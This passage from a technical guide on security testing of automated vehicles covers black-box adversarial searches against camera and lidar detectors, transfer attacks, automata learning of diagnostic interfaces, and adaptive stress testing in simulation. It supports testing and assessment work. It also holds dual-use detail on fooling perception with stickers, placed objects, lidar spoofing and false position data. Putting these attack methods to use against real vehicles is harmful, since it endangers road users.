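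| Score-based search | A confidence score for each input | Hundreds to tens of thousands of queries | The scores are missing, rounded or noisy |
| Decision-based search | The final label | Up to millions of queries | The budget runs out, or the label varies from trial to trial |
| Automata learning | The reply to every message | Many message sequences, each after a reset | The replies are inconsistent, or the list of messages is incomplete |

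### Transfer from a substitute model

Networks trained for the same task often share weaknesses, so an input that fools one may fool another. The tester can therefore do most of the work on a substitute:

1. Obtain a public model for the same task, or train one on pictures labelled with the target's own answers.
2. Use white-box access to the substitute to calculate a change that fools it.
3. Try the result on the target.

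If the substitute is a public model, only the last step involves the target. Training a substitute on the target's answers takes extra queries, but neither option requires scores. Shuvo and Hossain used a substitute to design their picture of a car on the road.

Transfer fails when the two models rely on different features. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) notes that it is especially unreliable when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as "120" for a 30 km/h sign, rather than any error. The choice of substitute also matters. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) tested objects shaped to mislead one lidar detector on other detectors, and concluded that objects transfer better when they are made using detectors that are easier to attack. A tester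 should therefore try several substitutes before giving up.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

A detector usually gives a confidence score with each object, such as 0.90 for a stop sign. With white-box access, a tester can calculate the gradient of this score, a list of numbers showing how quickly the score changes as each input value changes. Without that access, the tester can estimate the gradient from pairs of queries, as Ilyas and colleagues do:

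g ≈ (1/(2nσ)) Σ [f(x + σu_i) − f(x − σu_i)] u_i

The sum runs from i = 1 to n, and the symbols mean the following:

- x is the current input, written as a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses.
- f(x) is the score that the system returns for x.
- u_i is a random direction, a list as long as x with each entry drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- σ is the size of the trial change.
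- n is the number of pairs, so one estimate takes 2n queries.
- g is the estimated gradient.

Each pair tests a direction and its opposite. The formula adds that direction to the estimate in proportion to the difference between the two scores.

Suppose that x has only two values, the brightness of the left and right halves of a sign, and that both are 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is 0.90 and σ is 0.1. The two random directions are u₁ = (1, 0.5) and u₂ = (−0.5, 1), which gives four queries:

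| Query | Brightness (left, right) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| x + σu₁ | (0.60, 0.55) | 0.87 |
| x − σu₁ | (0.40, 0.45) | 0.93 |
| x + σu₂ | (0.45, 0.60) | 0.94 |
| x − σu₂ | (0.55, 0.40) | 0.86 |

The differences are −0.06 and 0.08, and 2nσ is 0.4, so

g ≈ [−0.06 × (1, 0.5) + 0.08 × (−0.5, 1)] / 0.4 = (−0.25, 0.125).

The score therefore falls as the left half gets brighter and rises as the right half does. To lower it, the tester brightens the left half by 0.1 and darkens the right half by 0.1. The scores in this example are invented from a true gradient of (−0.4, 0.2), so the new score is 0.84, lower than in any of the four trials. The estimated gradient was too small, but this does no harm because the usual update uses only the sign of each entry. The tester then repeats the process from the new picture and trims any change that exceeds the perturbation budget. A real picture has many thousands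 of values, so each estimate is much rougher and the search takes many steps.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of everyday pictures. The method made the classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label to 99.2% of 1,000 pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries.

The method needs precise scores. If the system in the example rounded its scores to one decimal place, all four queries would return 0.9 and the estimate would be zero. Random variation can also hide differences of a few hundredths, and *Output Randomization* (2021) proposes adding it as a defence. *NATTACK* (2019) reports that the method's performance varied between networks, probably because the scores of some networks change too abruptly for a stable estimate.

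Some score-based searches use no gradient at all. Square Attack, for example, changes a random square of the input and keeps the change only if the score moves in the right direction.

### A score-based search on traffic signs

Gao's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, applied a score-based search to a detector that sorts traffic signs into prohibitory, mandatory and danger signs. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, supported the work. The search used only the detector's outputs and concentrated on the area around each sign, because changes elsewhere had almost no effect. It worked at a lower resolution to save computation. In each of ten rounds it sampled 20 pixels to estimate the gradient, which comes to about 200 queries per sign if each pixel takes one query.

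The detector failed in 27% of cases after the first round and 61% after the tenth. Most of the failures were missed signs, which may be more dangerous than false detections because the car may not slow down. Random changes of the same average size caused far fewer failures, so the search made a difference. Gao also tried the altered pictures on three other detectors. These pictures still caused more failures than random changes did, but by a much smaller margin.

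In a simpler test with no search, two small patches placed at random on each sign caused 20% of detections to fail. Random patches are therefore a useful baseline, since optimising a sticker is not worth the effort if it does no better. All these tests used stored pictures, and the 61% figure comes from the strongest setting Gao tried, where the changes are easiest to see.

### Searching with labels alone

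If the system returns only a label, most small changes leave the output unchanged, so the gradient formula gives zero. A decision-based search avoids this by starting with an input that already gets the wrong label, even a conspicuous one, and moving it towards the original. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes the usual two stages of this search.

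The search begins by finding the boundary between the two labels. If the detector recognises a clean stop sign but misses one covered in paint, the tester tries a picture halfway between them. The next picture is closer to the clean sign if the detector misses this one, and closer to the painted sign if it doesn't. Each query halves the range that contains the boundary, so ten queries locate it to within about a thousandth of the original distance between the two pictures.

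The tester then makes small changes around that point and notes which ones alter the label. The results show the approximate direction of the boundary, so the tester can move along it to a point that requires a smaller change to the sign.

When a system returns only a label, without a score, the search can take a very large number of queries. Ilyas and colleagues replaced the missing score by adding random noise to a picture many times and counting how often the wrong label remained. Their search succeeded on 90% of 100 pictures but took a median of 2.7 million queries, over 200 times as many as with scores. Later methods aim to use fewer, but *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still describes score-based attacks as generally stronger.

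On a track, the tester may see only whether the car brakes, not a label. A decision-based search could use "braked" and "did not brake" as its two labels. But near the boundary between them, the same sign may make the car brake in one run and not in the next, and a single misleading run can send the search in the wrong direction. The tester would have to repeat each trial, which makes the search even slower.

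### Learning the states of a communication interface

Other parts of a car exchange messages, and their weaknesses often involve the order of those messages. A control unit, for example, has a diagnostic interface through which a workshop can read fault codes or install software. The unit should allow some of these actions only after the workshop sends a valid key.

Fuzzing tests such an interface by sending random or partly random messages and watching for errors. Marksteiner, Marko and colleagues (2021), in *A Process to Facilitate Automated Automotive Cybersecurity Testing*, warn that fuzzing can damage vehicle components. Automata learning is more systematic. It builds a state machine, which maps the conditions the unit can be in and how each message moves it from one to another.

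Stefan Marksteiner developed this approach for vehicles in two theses at Mälardalen University in Sweden. Marksteiner (2024), in *Model-Driven Security Test Case Generation Using Threat Modeling and Automata Learning*, explains that long supply chains and non-disclosure policies often leave testers with only black-box access. The doctoral thesis, *Formal Methods-Based Security Testing Utilizing Threat Modeling, Automata Learning, and Model Checking* (2025), adds ways to check the learned machine against security rules and derive test cases from it. The process works as follows:

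1. Choose a list of messages, such as "request access", "send correct key", "send wrong key" and "read memory".
2. Reset the unit, send a sequence of messages and record every reply. Repeat this with other sequences.
3. Group the sequences into states. Two sequences lead to the same state if the unit then answers every follow-up message in the same way. If it refuses "read memory" after a reset but allows it after the correct key, the tester has found two states.
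4. Compare the resulting machine with the unit on new sequences. If a reply differs from the prediction, use that sequence to correct the machine.
5. Let software check every path through the machine against rules such as "never accept a wrong key", and replay any violation on the real unit.

Marksteiner, Sjödin and Sirjani (2025), in *From Automata Learning to Model Checking*, applied this to a control unit that a large European supplier had made for a Chinese car. The learned machine had eight states. The unit met two of four security requirements, those on authentication and access to critical functions. It failed the confidentiality requirement because its messages are unencrypted. It also accepted a wrong key after the tester had sent the correct one. This departs from the standard for the interface, but it doesn't show that an outsider could get in without the correct key. The researchers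 already knew about the fault and did not replay it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a known weakness.

*Bridging the Gap* (2024) points out that no general procedure can establish that the machine matches the system, so the comparison in step 4 must rely on samples and is never complete. For the control unit, Marksteiner and colleagues used 50 random sequences of 20 to 50 messages. If a unit understood ten messages and misbehaved only after a particular run of five, 50 random sequences of about 35 messages would have less than a 2% chance of containing that run.

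The method also fails if the crucial message is not on the list or if the unit does not reset properly. Timeouts cause trouble too, because the same message may then get different replies. Marksteiner and colleagues leave timeouts out of the learned machine but can add them afterwards to check whether the security rules still hold.

### Why a failed search does not show robustness

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines a failed search as one that uses up its query budget without success. A failure therefore shows only that one algorithm found no harmful input within one budget. A different algorithm might find one immediately, and the same algorithm might find one with more queries.

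The choice of search algorithm can greatly affect how many weaknesses a test finds. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) compares three score-based searches on the same image classifier, ResNet-50, with up to 10,000 queries for each of 100 pictures. The searches succeeded on 25%, 43% and 81% of the pictures. A change of strategy raised the second search's success rate from 43% to 70%. A laboratory that ran only the weakest search would have recorded no weakness for three-quarters of the pictures.

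Average query counts can also mislead. *STROKE* (2026) follows the standard practice of counting every failed search at the full query limit. If eight searches succeed after 500 queries each and two fail at 10,000, the average is 2,400, which is far from the count for any single search. A report should therefore give the algorithm, both budgets, the success rate, and the median and average query counts.

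Lidar research shows that results for one attack can differ widely. *LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that tries to hide objects from lidar detectors by adding a few points, which an attacker could produce with a small 3D-printed object. The search keeps 20 candidate arrangements of these points, favours those that most reduce the detector's confidence, and combines and randomly alters them for up to 1,000 generations. The attack succeeded in up to 90% of attempts.

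Two research groups tested the attack again in 2026 and found smaller effects. In *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026), the attack was limited to 1,000 queries per object and lowered one detector's average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 70.4 to 52.5. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack on four other detectors, and their precision typically fell by less than 2.6%. A success rate and a drop in precision are different measures, but the effects depended on the detector and the set-up.

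The detectors tested by Chandorkar and colleagues had serious weaknesses that the one black-box search did not find. In a white-box attack, the researchers used internal access to shift the existing lidar points, and precision for cars fell by up to 91%. That attack had more freedom than one that only adds a few points, so access to the model explains only part of the gap between the white-box and black-box results. Still, the white-box results make it hard to accept their conclusion that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks.

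White-box access is most useful when the input has many values, the query budget is small or a defence interferes with the search. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a defence that detects a series of suspiciously similar queries. On average, it did so within 20 queries on one set of images and 45 on another. Such a defence could stop a search without correcting any of the network's mistakes, and it could miss an attack developed on a substitute model, which may need only one query. If a supplier lets a laboratory query its model online, the laboratory should ask whether such a defence is active and also test the model without it.

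Black-box attacks sometimes do more damage than white-box attacks. Gkillas and colleagues attacked a network that assigns each lidar point to a class such as road or pedestrian. Without an attack, the overlap between the network's answers and the correct ones was 64.7%. A white-box attack reduced it to 38.3%, but the black-box Square Attack, with 1,000 queries and the same limit on each change, reduced it to 19.5%. One possible reason is that the white-box attack took 40 steps of one-fortieth of the limit, so it could change a value by the full limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. The paper describes white-box attacks as an upper bound on the risk, which this result contradicts. A laboratory with full access should therefore run a black-box search too.

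### Where to search and what to confirm on the vehicle

Suppose a score-based search uses 50 pairs for each gradient estimate and takes 200 steps. It needs

50 × 2 × 200 = 20,000 queries.

On a bench that handles 20 queries a second, 20,000 queries take about 17 minutes. On a track, at five minutes a run, they take about 69 days of driving day and night. The 2.7 million queries of the label-only search would take about 38 hours on the bench and almost 26 years on the track.

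Some searches need far fewer queries. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) combines queries with information learned from other models. On one image classifier, it produced a wrong label chosen in advance for 64% of pictures, with about 60 queries on average. These were digital changes to stored pictures. Sixty runs on a track would take only five hours, but somebody would also have to print and mount each new version, and the light would change between runs. The search therefore has to run on a bench, with the track reserved for testing the best candidates.

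The bench could be the car's camera unit facing a screen, provided that the tester can read the unit's output, or it could be the model alone. In the system that Gkillas and colleagues built, the model stays in its own software environment and the test software reaches it through a web interface. One address returns the model's outputs and another returns gradients. A supplier could leave out the second address to give a laboratory black-box access without handing over the model. A laboratory with neither option has to search on a substitute, and many of the candidates it finds will not transfer.

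An attack found on the bench is only a candidate until the tester has confirmed several things on the vehicle:

- The car runs the same software version as the bench.
- The attack still works after printing, through the real lens, and as the distance and light change.
- It works more often than a random pattern of the same size and colours, and the car behaves normally with the unaltered sign.
- The car's driving changes.

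Testing ten candidates, a random pattern and an unaltered sign ten times each takes 120 runs, or ten hours at five minutes a run. To test a communication interface, the tester replays the suspicious message sequence on the control unit in the stationary car.

If an attack works on the bench but fails on the car, the tester should find out what stopped it. The printer may have changed the colours, or the car may have checked the camera against another sensor. The tester can then add that step to the bench test and search again. Chen and colleagues included a similar step from the start. Before each query, their software simulated how a lidar unit would scan the printed object, so the search favoured shapes that would still work after a real scan.

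## Searching for dangerous traffic situations in simulation

The searches described so far change a picture, an object or a message until a component makes a mistake. A tester can also search for dangerous traffic situations by varying the behaviour of other road users, the timing of an attack and the disturbances to the sensors, and observing how the simulated car drives. This requires either the ADS software running in a simulator or, if the tester can only observe the car from outside, a model built from its recorded reactions.

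### Turning a scenario into numbers

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers on this kind of search. It distinguishes a functional scenario, described in words, from a logical scenario, which gives each quantity a range. Picking one value from every range produces a case that a simulator can run.

Suppose that an automated car is travelling at 108 km/h (30 m/s) when another car cuts in, and somebody shines a bright light at the automated car's camera. The logical scenario might be:

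| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Gap when the other car cuts in | 5 to 60 metres |
| Speed of the other car | 15 to 30 m/s |
| Time it takes to change lane | 1 to 5 seconds |
| Start of the light | 3 seconds before the cut-in to 3 seconds after |
| Duration of the light | 0.5 to 5 seconds |

Ten values for each parameter give 100,000 cases. At 100 seconds a run, which is roughly what one detailed simulation in Tallinn needed, they would take 116 days. A search tries to find the dangerous cases with far fewer runs:

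1. Choose some starting values.
2. Simulate them and record how every vehicle moves.
3. Score how close each run came to causing harm.
4. Change the values, favouring those that gave the most dangerous scores.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then examine the worst runs.

Varying the attack and the traffic together makes sense, because a tester who fixes the traffic in advance may dismiss an attack that would be dangerous half a second earlier or ten metres closer. The attack's duration also matters. Zhang and colleagues point out that if glare makes a camera miss a vehicle in only one frame, the tracking software will probably correct the error.

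### Scoring danger

Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed:

time to collision = gap / closing speed.

With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the time to collision is 2 seconds. The tester usually records the lowest value in each run. Minimum distance is the smallest gap between the car and anything else. A rule violation is an event such as leaving the lane or failing to stop for a pedestrian.

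Each of these scores can mislead a search. If the automated car follows a lorry 5 metres ahead and both travel at a steady 108 km/h, the time to collision is infinite, so a search that uses only this score will ignore the tailgating. If the tester measures time to collision only to the vehicle ahead, the search will also miss crashes from behind after needless braking. Minimum distance can instead exaggerate danger, because it ranks creeping past a parked car with half a metre to spare as worse than following the lorry. A rule violation either happens or doesn't, so scoring violations alone doesn't show whether the search is getting closer to one.

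Rules also need careful wording. Celik, Ukkusuri and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicle Stacks to Physical Adversaries*, translate US safety standards and driving regulations into temporal logic, which lets software check a condition over time. One of their examples is

always (pedestrian on the crossing → eventually (car stopped before the crossing)).

This formula has no deadline, so a car that drove past one pedestrian and stopped for the next would satisfy it. The example is only an illustration, but an assessor should read the formulas as well as their descriptions.

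A tester can reduce these problems by recording several scores, including one for the vehicle behind, and running a separate search for each.

### Choosing the next run

Evolutionary search, which Chen and colleagues used to place extra lidar points, repeatedly combines and alters the most dangerous scenarios. It might take the gap from one and the timing of the light from another. This works well if similar scenarios get similar scores, but the search may converge on one type of crash and miss the others.

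Fuzzing randomly changes traffic scenarios, just as it does messages. It needs little knowledge of the system and can find unexpected failures, but it wastes many runs unless a score guides it. *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software* (Roberts, 2025) describes FuzzSense, a design that varies the scenario in one stage and the sensor data in another.

Adaptive stress testing trains a program to choose a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's next step or an error in a sensor reading, at every moment of the run. Because the program chooses as the run unfolds, it can learn sequences of disturbances that would be hard to describe with a few parameters. However, training takes longer, and the method needs a probability for each disturbance.

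| Method | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | A few parameters set before the run | Converges on one type of crash |
| Fuzzing | Finding unexpected failures with little preparation | Many wasted runs |
| Adaptive stress testing | Sequences of events, and the most likely route to an accident | Depends on realistic probabilities |

### The reward in adaptive stress testing

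Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give the program a reward at each step. Without an optional extra hint, it is

- 0 if the failure has occurred
- −α − βd if time has run out without a failure
- −g(a) at any other step.

Here a is the disturbance chosen at that step, and g(a) is a penalty that grows as the disturbance becomes less likely. The distance d is how far the run was from a failure when it ended, α is a large number, and β sets how much the distance matters.

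If P(a) is the probability of a disturbance and the penalty is g(a) = −ln P(a), adding the penalties is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward is the most likely one. The large α ensures that even a very unlikely failure gets a higher total reward than a run without a failure.

In one of their examples, a car approaches a crossing at 40 km/h from 35 metres away, and a pedestrian starts to cross at 1 m/s. The program controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. With α at 100,000 and β at 10,000, a run that ends with the pedestrian 3 metres from the car scores about −130,000, and one that ends at 1 metre scores about −110,000. Because closer runs score higher, the program can learn to bring the two together before it has caused a collision.

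*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) treats the simulator as a black box. It assumes that the simulator's internal state is hidden and that the program can observe only whether a failure occurred and how likely the last step was.

Koren and colleagues argue that finding the most likely failure puts an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure. That holds only if the search has found the most likely one, and they acknowledge that it can get stuck on a less likely one. The limit also applies to each sequence of events separately, so a thousand rarer sequences could together be much more likely than the single most likely sequence.

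### Why likelihood is the wrong weight for an attacker

This weighting is sensible for accidents, because engineers should usually fix a frequent failure before a rare one of equal severity. But it has the same flaw as the exposure rating in ISO 26262 when applied to attacks, because an attacker can make a rare event happen.

The problem is worse for attacks that last. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) assumes that disturbances at different moments are independent. Suppose the simulator takes ten steps a second and the camera has a 1% chance of going blind at each step. Two seconds of blindness then have a probability of 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which gives a penalty of about 92. If a pedestrian unexpectedly steps backwards once in 10,000 crossings, the penalty is only about 9. The search will therefore report the pedestrian and avoid the blinded camera, even though an attacker with a strong torch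 can blind a camera for two seconds almost as easily as for a tenth of a second.

A tester can keep the probabilities for events the attacker doesn't control, such as the pedestrian's movements, and replace those for the attack with a penalty based on its feasibility. The search should apply this penalty once, when the attack starts, and add none for continuing to shine the light.

*AST-SafeSec* (Kaloudi and Li, 2023) extends adaptive stress testing to search for attacks and random sensor faults together. The attack acts through the sensor data and can begin during normal operation or after a failure. In a trial on an autonomous-vehicle scenario, Kaloudi and Li added an attack to the vehicle's random sensor disturbances. The search found an incident caused by the interaction of the attack and the faults, along with the most likely path to it.

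Chance alone would rarely produce such a combination. If a sensor fails for two seconds once an hour and a two-second attack begins at a random moment, they overlap about once in 900 attacks. A search can make them coincide. But AST-SafeSec still looks for the most likely path, so its results depend on the probability the tester assigns to the attack. The tester should also ask whether an attacker could know that the sensor had failed. If not, the attack would coincide with the failure only by chance.

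### The Tallinn experiments

Researchers at Tallinn University of Technology applied the same safety criteria to normal and attacked runs of an automated shuttle. *Combined Safety and Cybersecurity Testing Methodology* (2022) introduced the approach, and Roberts' thesis gives the detailed results. In simulation, the shuttle's Autoware-based software had to overtake a slow car. A run counted as a violation if the shuttle collided, came within half a metre of the car, made an emergency stop or failed to finish.

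The researchers varied the other car's speed and starting distance to create 15 scenarios and ran each one 50 times without an attack. The shuttle overtook safely in only 43.9% of the 750 runs, and 20.4% ended in a collision. They then chose the most reliable scenario and one of the least reliable, and simulated a roadside device that sends false points to the lidar.

The attack had four settings: point density, point frequency, duration and location. Each had three possible values, giving 81 combinations. The researchers tested nine of them, again 50 times each.

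| Scenario | Safe overtaking | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, no attack | 86% | 4% |
| Reliable, attacked | 28% | 34% |
| Unreliable, no attack | 10% | 18% |
| Unreliable, attacked | 7% | 22% |

The attack had a large effect in scenarios that the software normally handled, but little effect in those where it usually failed. A laboratory that attacks a car only in the most difficult scenarios may therefore underestimate the attack's effect.

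The last row uses only six combinations because the thesis lists every outcome for the other three as zero, including success. These cannot be real results, since each run must end somehow. The thesis includes the zeros in its average and reports 14.7% collisions, which would mean the attack made the shuttle safer. Checking that the outcomes add up to 100% is a quick way to catch such errors.

Roberts concludes that the density of the false points affects the collision rate. In the reliable scenario, however, the rate averages 41% at the lowest density, 18% at the middle one and 44% at the highest. Nine tests are too few to separate the effect of density from its interactions with the other settings. They work better as a first screening, followed by a search around the worst combinations.

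In a second experiment, the researchers gave the planning software either a false position for the shuttle or the correct position after a delay. They ran the overtaking scenario 300 times without an attack and 100 times with each version of the attack.

| Position data | Safe overtaking | Collisions | Emergency stop in the passing lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52% | 5% | 19% |
| Small sideways error | 24% | 24% | 34% |
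| Medium sideways error | 2% | 5% | 81% |
| Sideways error of about 1 metre | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| 0.3 seconds late | 51% | 20% | 16% |
| 1 second late | 29% | 41% | 14% |

The smallest sideways error, which Roberts puts at 20 to 25 centimetres, caused more collisions than the larger ones. With a larger error, the shuttle usually braked and got stuck in the passing lane. A search that assumes a stronger attack is always more dangerous would move towards the larger errors, which caused fewer collisions.

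The delay results show how a poorly chosen metric can hide a danger. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, collisions rose from 5% of runs without an attack to 20%, but the success rate barely changed, and Roberts describes short delays as having minimal impact. The published outcomes leave out about 10% of the runs without an attack. Even if all of these were collisions, the collision rate without an attack would be only 15%.

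This attack requires access to the shuttle's internal network, so it is not a black-box attack by a stranger. Roberts notes that an outside attacker might cause a similar position error with false satellite signals or lidar data, depending on the vehicle's sensors.

### Attacks by driving or placing objects

Some attackers can endanger the car without a laser or network access, by driving near it or leaving something beside the road in a way that most people would consider normal.

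*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) studies an attacker who drives another car along a path chosen to mislead the victim's forecast of where that car will go next. The paper limits the attacker's speed and acceleration to what a real car can do, and excludes reckless driving. Without such limits, a search would soon produce crashes by ramming the victim, and testers would learn nothing about the ADS from them.

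*Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) trains an attacking car to take risks while driving in a socially acceptable way. There were many more crashes in a million simulated episodes with the attacker than in a million without it. In one episode, the car under attack hit the car ahead rather than let the car behind hit it. Its training had treated the two crashes as equally bad, regardless of who would be responsible.

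An attacker may also aim to stop the car. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) presents PlanFuzz, a fuzzing tool that looks for situations in which planning software becomes too cautious to do its job. It measures how close the planner is to such a decision, which guides the search even before the decision changes. PlanFuzz found nine previously unknown weaknesses in three planners from open-source driving systems, with no false alarms. A search that counts only collisions would miss all of them, because the car stops instead of colliding. The weaknesses matter most to taxi and delivery services.

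*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that makes an automated vehicle predict that a car parked at the roadside will pull out across its path. The attacker places ordinary items, such as pieces of cardboard, around the parked car. These change the outline that the victim's lidar software draws around the car from one moment to the next, so the car seems to move. The items are easy to place, but working out where to put them is difficult because the attacker needs the victim's software models, perhaps from taking apart an identical vehicle, and has to record lidar data on the approach beforehand.

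*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) produces a similar effect with a pattern on another vehicle. In one case, the automated car planned to overtake a vehicle that was about to turn right. The pattern shifted that vehicle's apparent position by 0.42, 0.77 and 1.16 metres over three frames. The vehicle seemed to be drifting into the automated car's path, so the planner abandoned the manoeuvre. In another case, the automated car braked hard. A single frame would show only a small position error, so a tester has to simulate the whole approach to find this kind of attack.

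### Sorting the failures

A long search can produce hundreds of crashes, many of them useless. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) reports that ordinary adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same types, and adds terms to the reward to counter this. The tester can also sort the results after the search.

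For each crash, the tester can calculate whether a competent driver could have avoided it. Suppose that the other car cuts in at 20 m/s while the automated car is travelling at 30 m/s, so the closing speed is 10 m/s. The stopping-distance formula used for cars A and B, with the closing speed as v, gives the gap needed to avoid a collision by braking:

10t + 10² / (2a).

Instant braking at 8 m/s² needs a gap of about 6 metres. An attentive driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 18 metres. If the gap was under 6 metres, braking could not have prevented the crash, and the tester can discard the crash unless steering would have helped. If the gap was over 18 metres, the ADS did worse than the attentive driver would have. Between the two, whether the ADS failed depends on the standard the tester has chosen.

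The tester should repeat the calculation for a point a few seconds earlier, since the ADS may already have driven into a position from which it could not avoid the crash. Zhang and colleagues argue that an ADS should tolerate some misbehaviour by others. The limit of that tolerance is unclear, since they know of no method for defining an ODD completely.

To merge duplicates, the tester can remove the disturbances from a failed run one at a time, rerunning it each time, and keep only those needed for the crash. Crashes that need the same disturbances, occur during the same manoeuvre and involve the same kind of impact then count as one finding. A report should include the range of values over which each finding occurs, because an attacker can reproduce a crash that happens at any gap from 18 to 30 metres far more easily than one that happens only at 22.4 metres.

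A search can also aim for variety from the start. Celik and colleagues use generative flow networks, which sample attacks in proportion to their scores and so produce many kinds of successful attack instead of concentrating on the highest-scoring ones. Training was difficult because most manoeuvres do no harm and score close to zero. They developed three remedies, which beat earlier methods on a grid puzzle, a statistical test problem and a simulated robot arm. These comparisons do not show whether the remedies find more dangerous driving manoeuvres.

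Finally, some failures come from the simulator. When Celik and colleagues connected Autoware to CARLA, they had to synchronise software that runs in real time with tools that advance in fixed steps, and they had trouble placing vehicles correctly. If an overloaded computer delivers each camera picture 0.2 seconds late, a car at 108 km/h travels 6 metres before its software receives the picture. The resulting crash would look like slow braking by the ADS.

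Several checks help to separate the two:

- Rerun the crash with the same settings, then with shorter time steps and on a less busy computer. If it disappears, suspect the simulator.
- Look for impossible events in the recording, such as vehicles that overlap at the start or jump between frames.
- Reproduce the crash in a second simulator if one is available.
- Check the failure criterion. The Tallinn simulation stopped after 40 seconds, so some of its unfinished runs were merely slow.

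An odd result can still be a real fault. The shuttle sometimes made an emergency stop for no visible reason. According to Roberts, the shuttle's body tilted in turns, and this made the lidar software mistake part of the road surface for an obstacle.

### What practitioners lack

*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 people who test or study automated driving. About 90% of those who test whole systems use black-box methods. In follow-up answers about their current methods' shortcomings, 59% mentioned too little variety in rare and extreme scenarios, 51% the gap between simulation and real driving, and 30% inadequate test criteria. One respondent noted that a low collision rate can result from frequent hard braking, which may cause rear-end collisions.

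Another said that after a failed system test, "it is hard to find what part went wrong". If the maker provides access, a tester can replace the perception output with a correct list of objects and rerun the crash. If the car still crashes, the fault probably lies in planning or control. An outside laboratory without this access can only hand over the recording.

Some testers use language models to write scenarios. In 76% of the follow-up answers on this subject, respondents complained of inaccurate results, such as a car that reaches 100 mph instantly. Models have improved since then, but a simple check on speed and acceleration will still catch such errors before they waste simulation time.

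Attacks came up in only 26% of the follow-up answers, and 84% of the people who raised them were academics. The sample partly explains this imbalance, since 59% of all respondents worked at research institutes. Celik and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, developers run many simulations but do not test for people who try to cause a crash through their driving or by placing objects. An assessor who receives a maker's simulation results should therefore ask whether the simulations included road users trying to cause harm.

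## Checking whether a fooled component makes the car unsafe

A laboratory that has found a working attack on a component still has to find out what the attack does to the car. A car may stop correctly at a junction even though its detector missed the stop sign in most of the camera's frames. It may also leave its lane because of an error too small to count as a failure in a test of the detector alone.

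Researchers have often not checked whether a fooled component makes the car unsafe. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences and called this problem the "AI-to-system semantic gap". Only 25.4% of the work measured any effect on driving. For camera object detection, the most studied target, the figure was 7.4%. In a comparable review of drone security, every attack paper tested the whole system. One reason for the gap in driving research is that an automated research vehicle costs about $250,000.

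### From a missed sign to a stopped car

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 56 km/h (35 mph) and an attacker has put a sticker on the sign. Several parts of the system can still keep the car safe.

The tracker remembers objects from one frame to the next. It typically drops an object only after the detector has missed it in a set number of consecutive frames, R. If the sticker hides the sign in a share p of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance that it hides the sign in R given frames in a row is

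p^R.

With p at 70%, this is 17% if R is 5, but less than one in a million if R is 40. At 20 frames a second, 40 frames last two seconds, and the car travels 31 metres in that time. Real misses cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so a tester should record the longest run of misses as well as the percentage of frames missed. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that even a 98% success rate against the detector may not be enough to affect tracking.

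How much other sensors help depends on the object. Lidar or radar can confirm that a pedestrian is in the road, but neither can normally read a sign. If a map lists a stop sign, the car can plan to stop there whatever the camera detects, but this fails if the sign is temporary or the map is outdated.

Rules applied after the neural network can also override its output. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs in the CARLA simulator without changing the programs' code. Two of the programs compare the network's planned path with the next satellite-navigation target, and steer towards the target if the two differ too much. Some attacks made the network plan a wrong turn that the car never made. Attacks that made a car stop carried over between programs more easily than attacks on steering.

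The planner's margin depends on how hard the car brakes. From 56 km/h, the car needs 20 metres to stop at 6 m/s² and 36 metres at 3.4 m/s². With harder braking, the car can still stop in time if it detects the sign later, so the detector has more chances to recognise it.

Finally, the view changes as the car approaches. A sign 40 metres away looks a quarter as wide as it does at 10 metres, and the sticker's pattern shrinks with it. To make the car miss its stop, the sticker has to work throughout the approach until the car is too close to brake in time. A sticker that works only at 8 metres works too late, because the car is already braking by then.

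### Stop-sign attacks on a complete driving system

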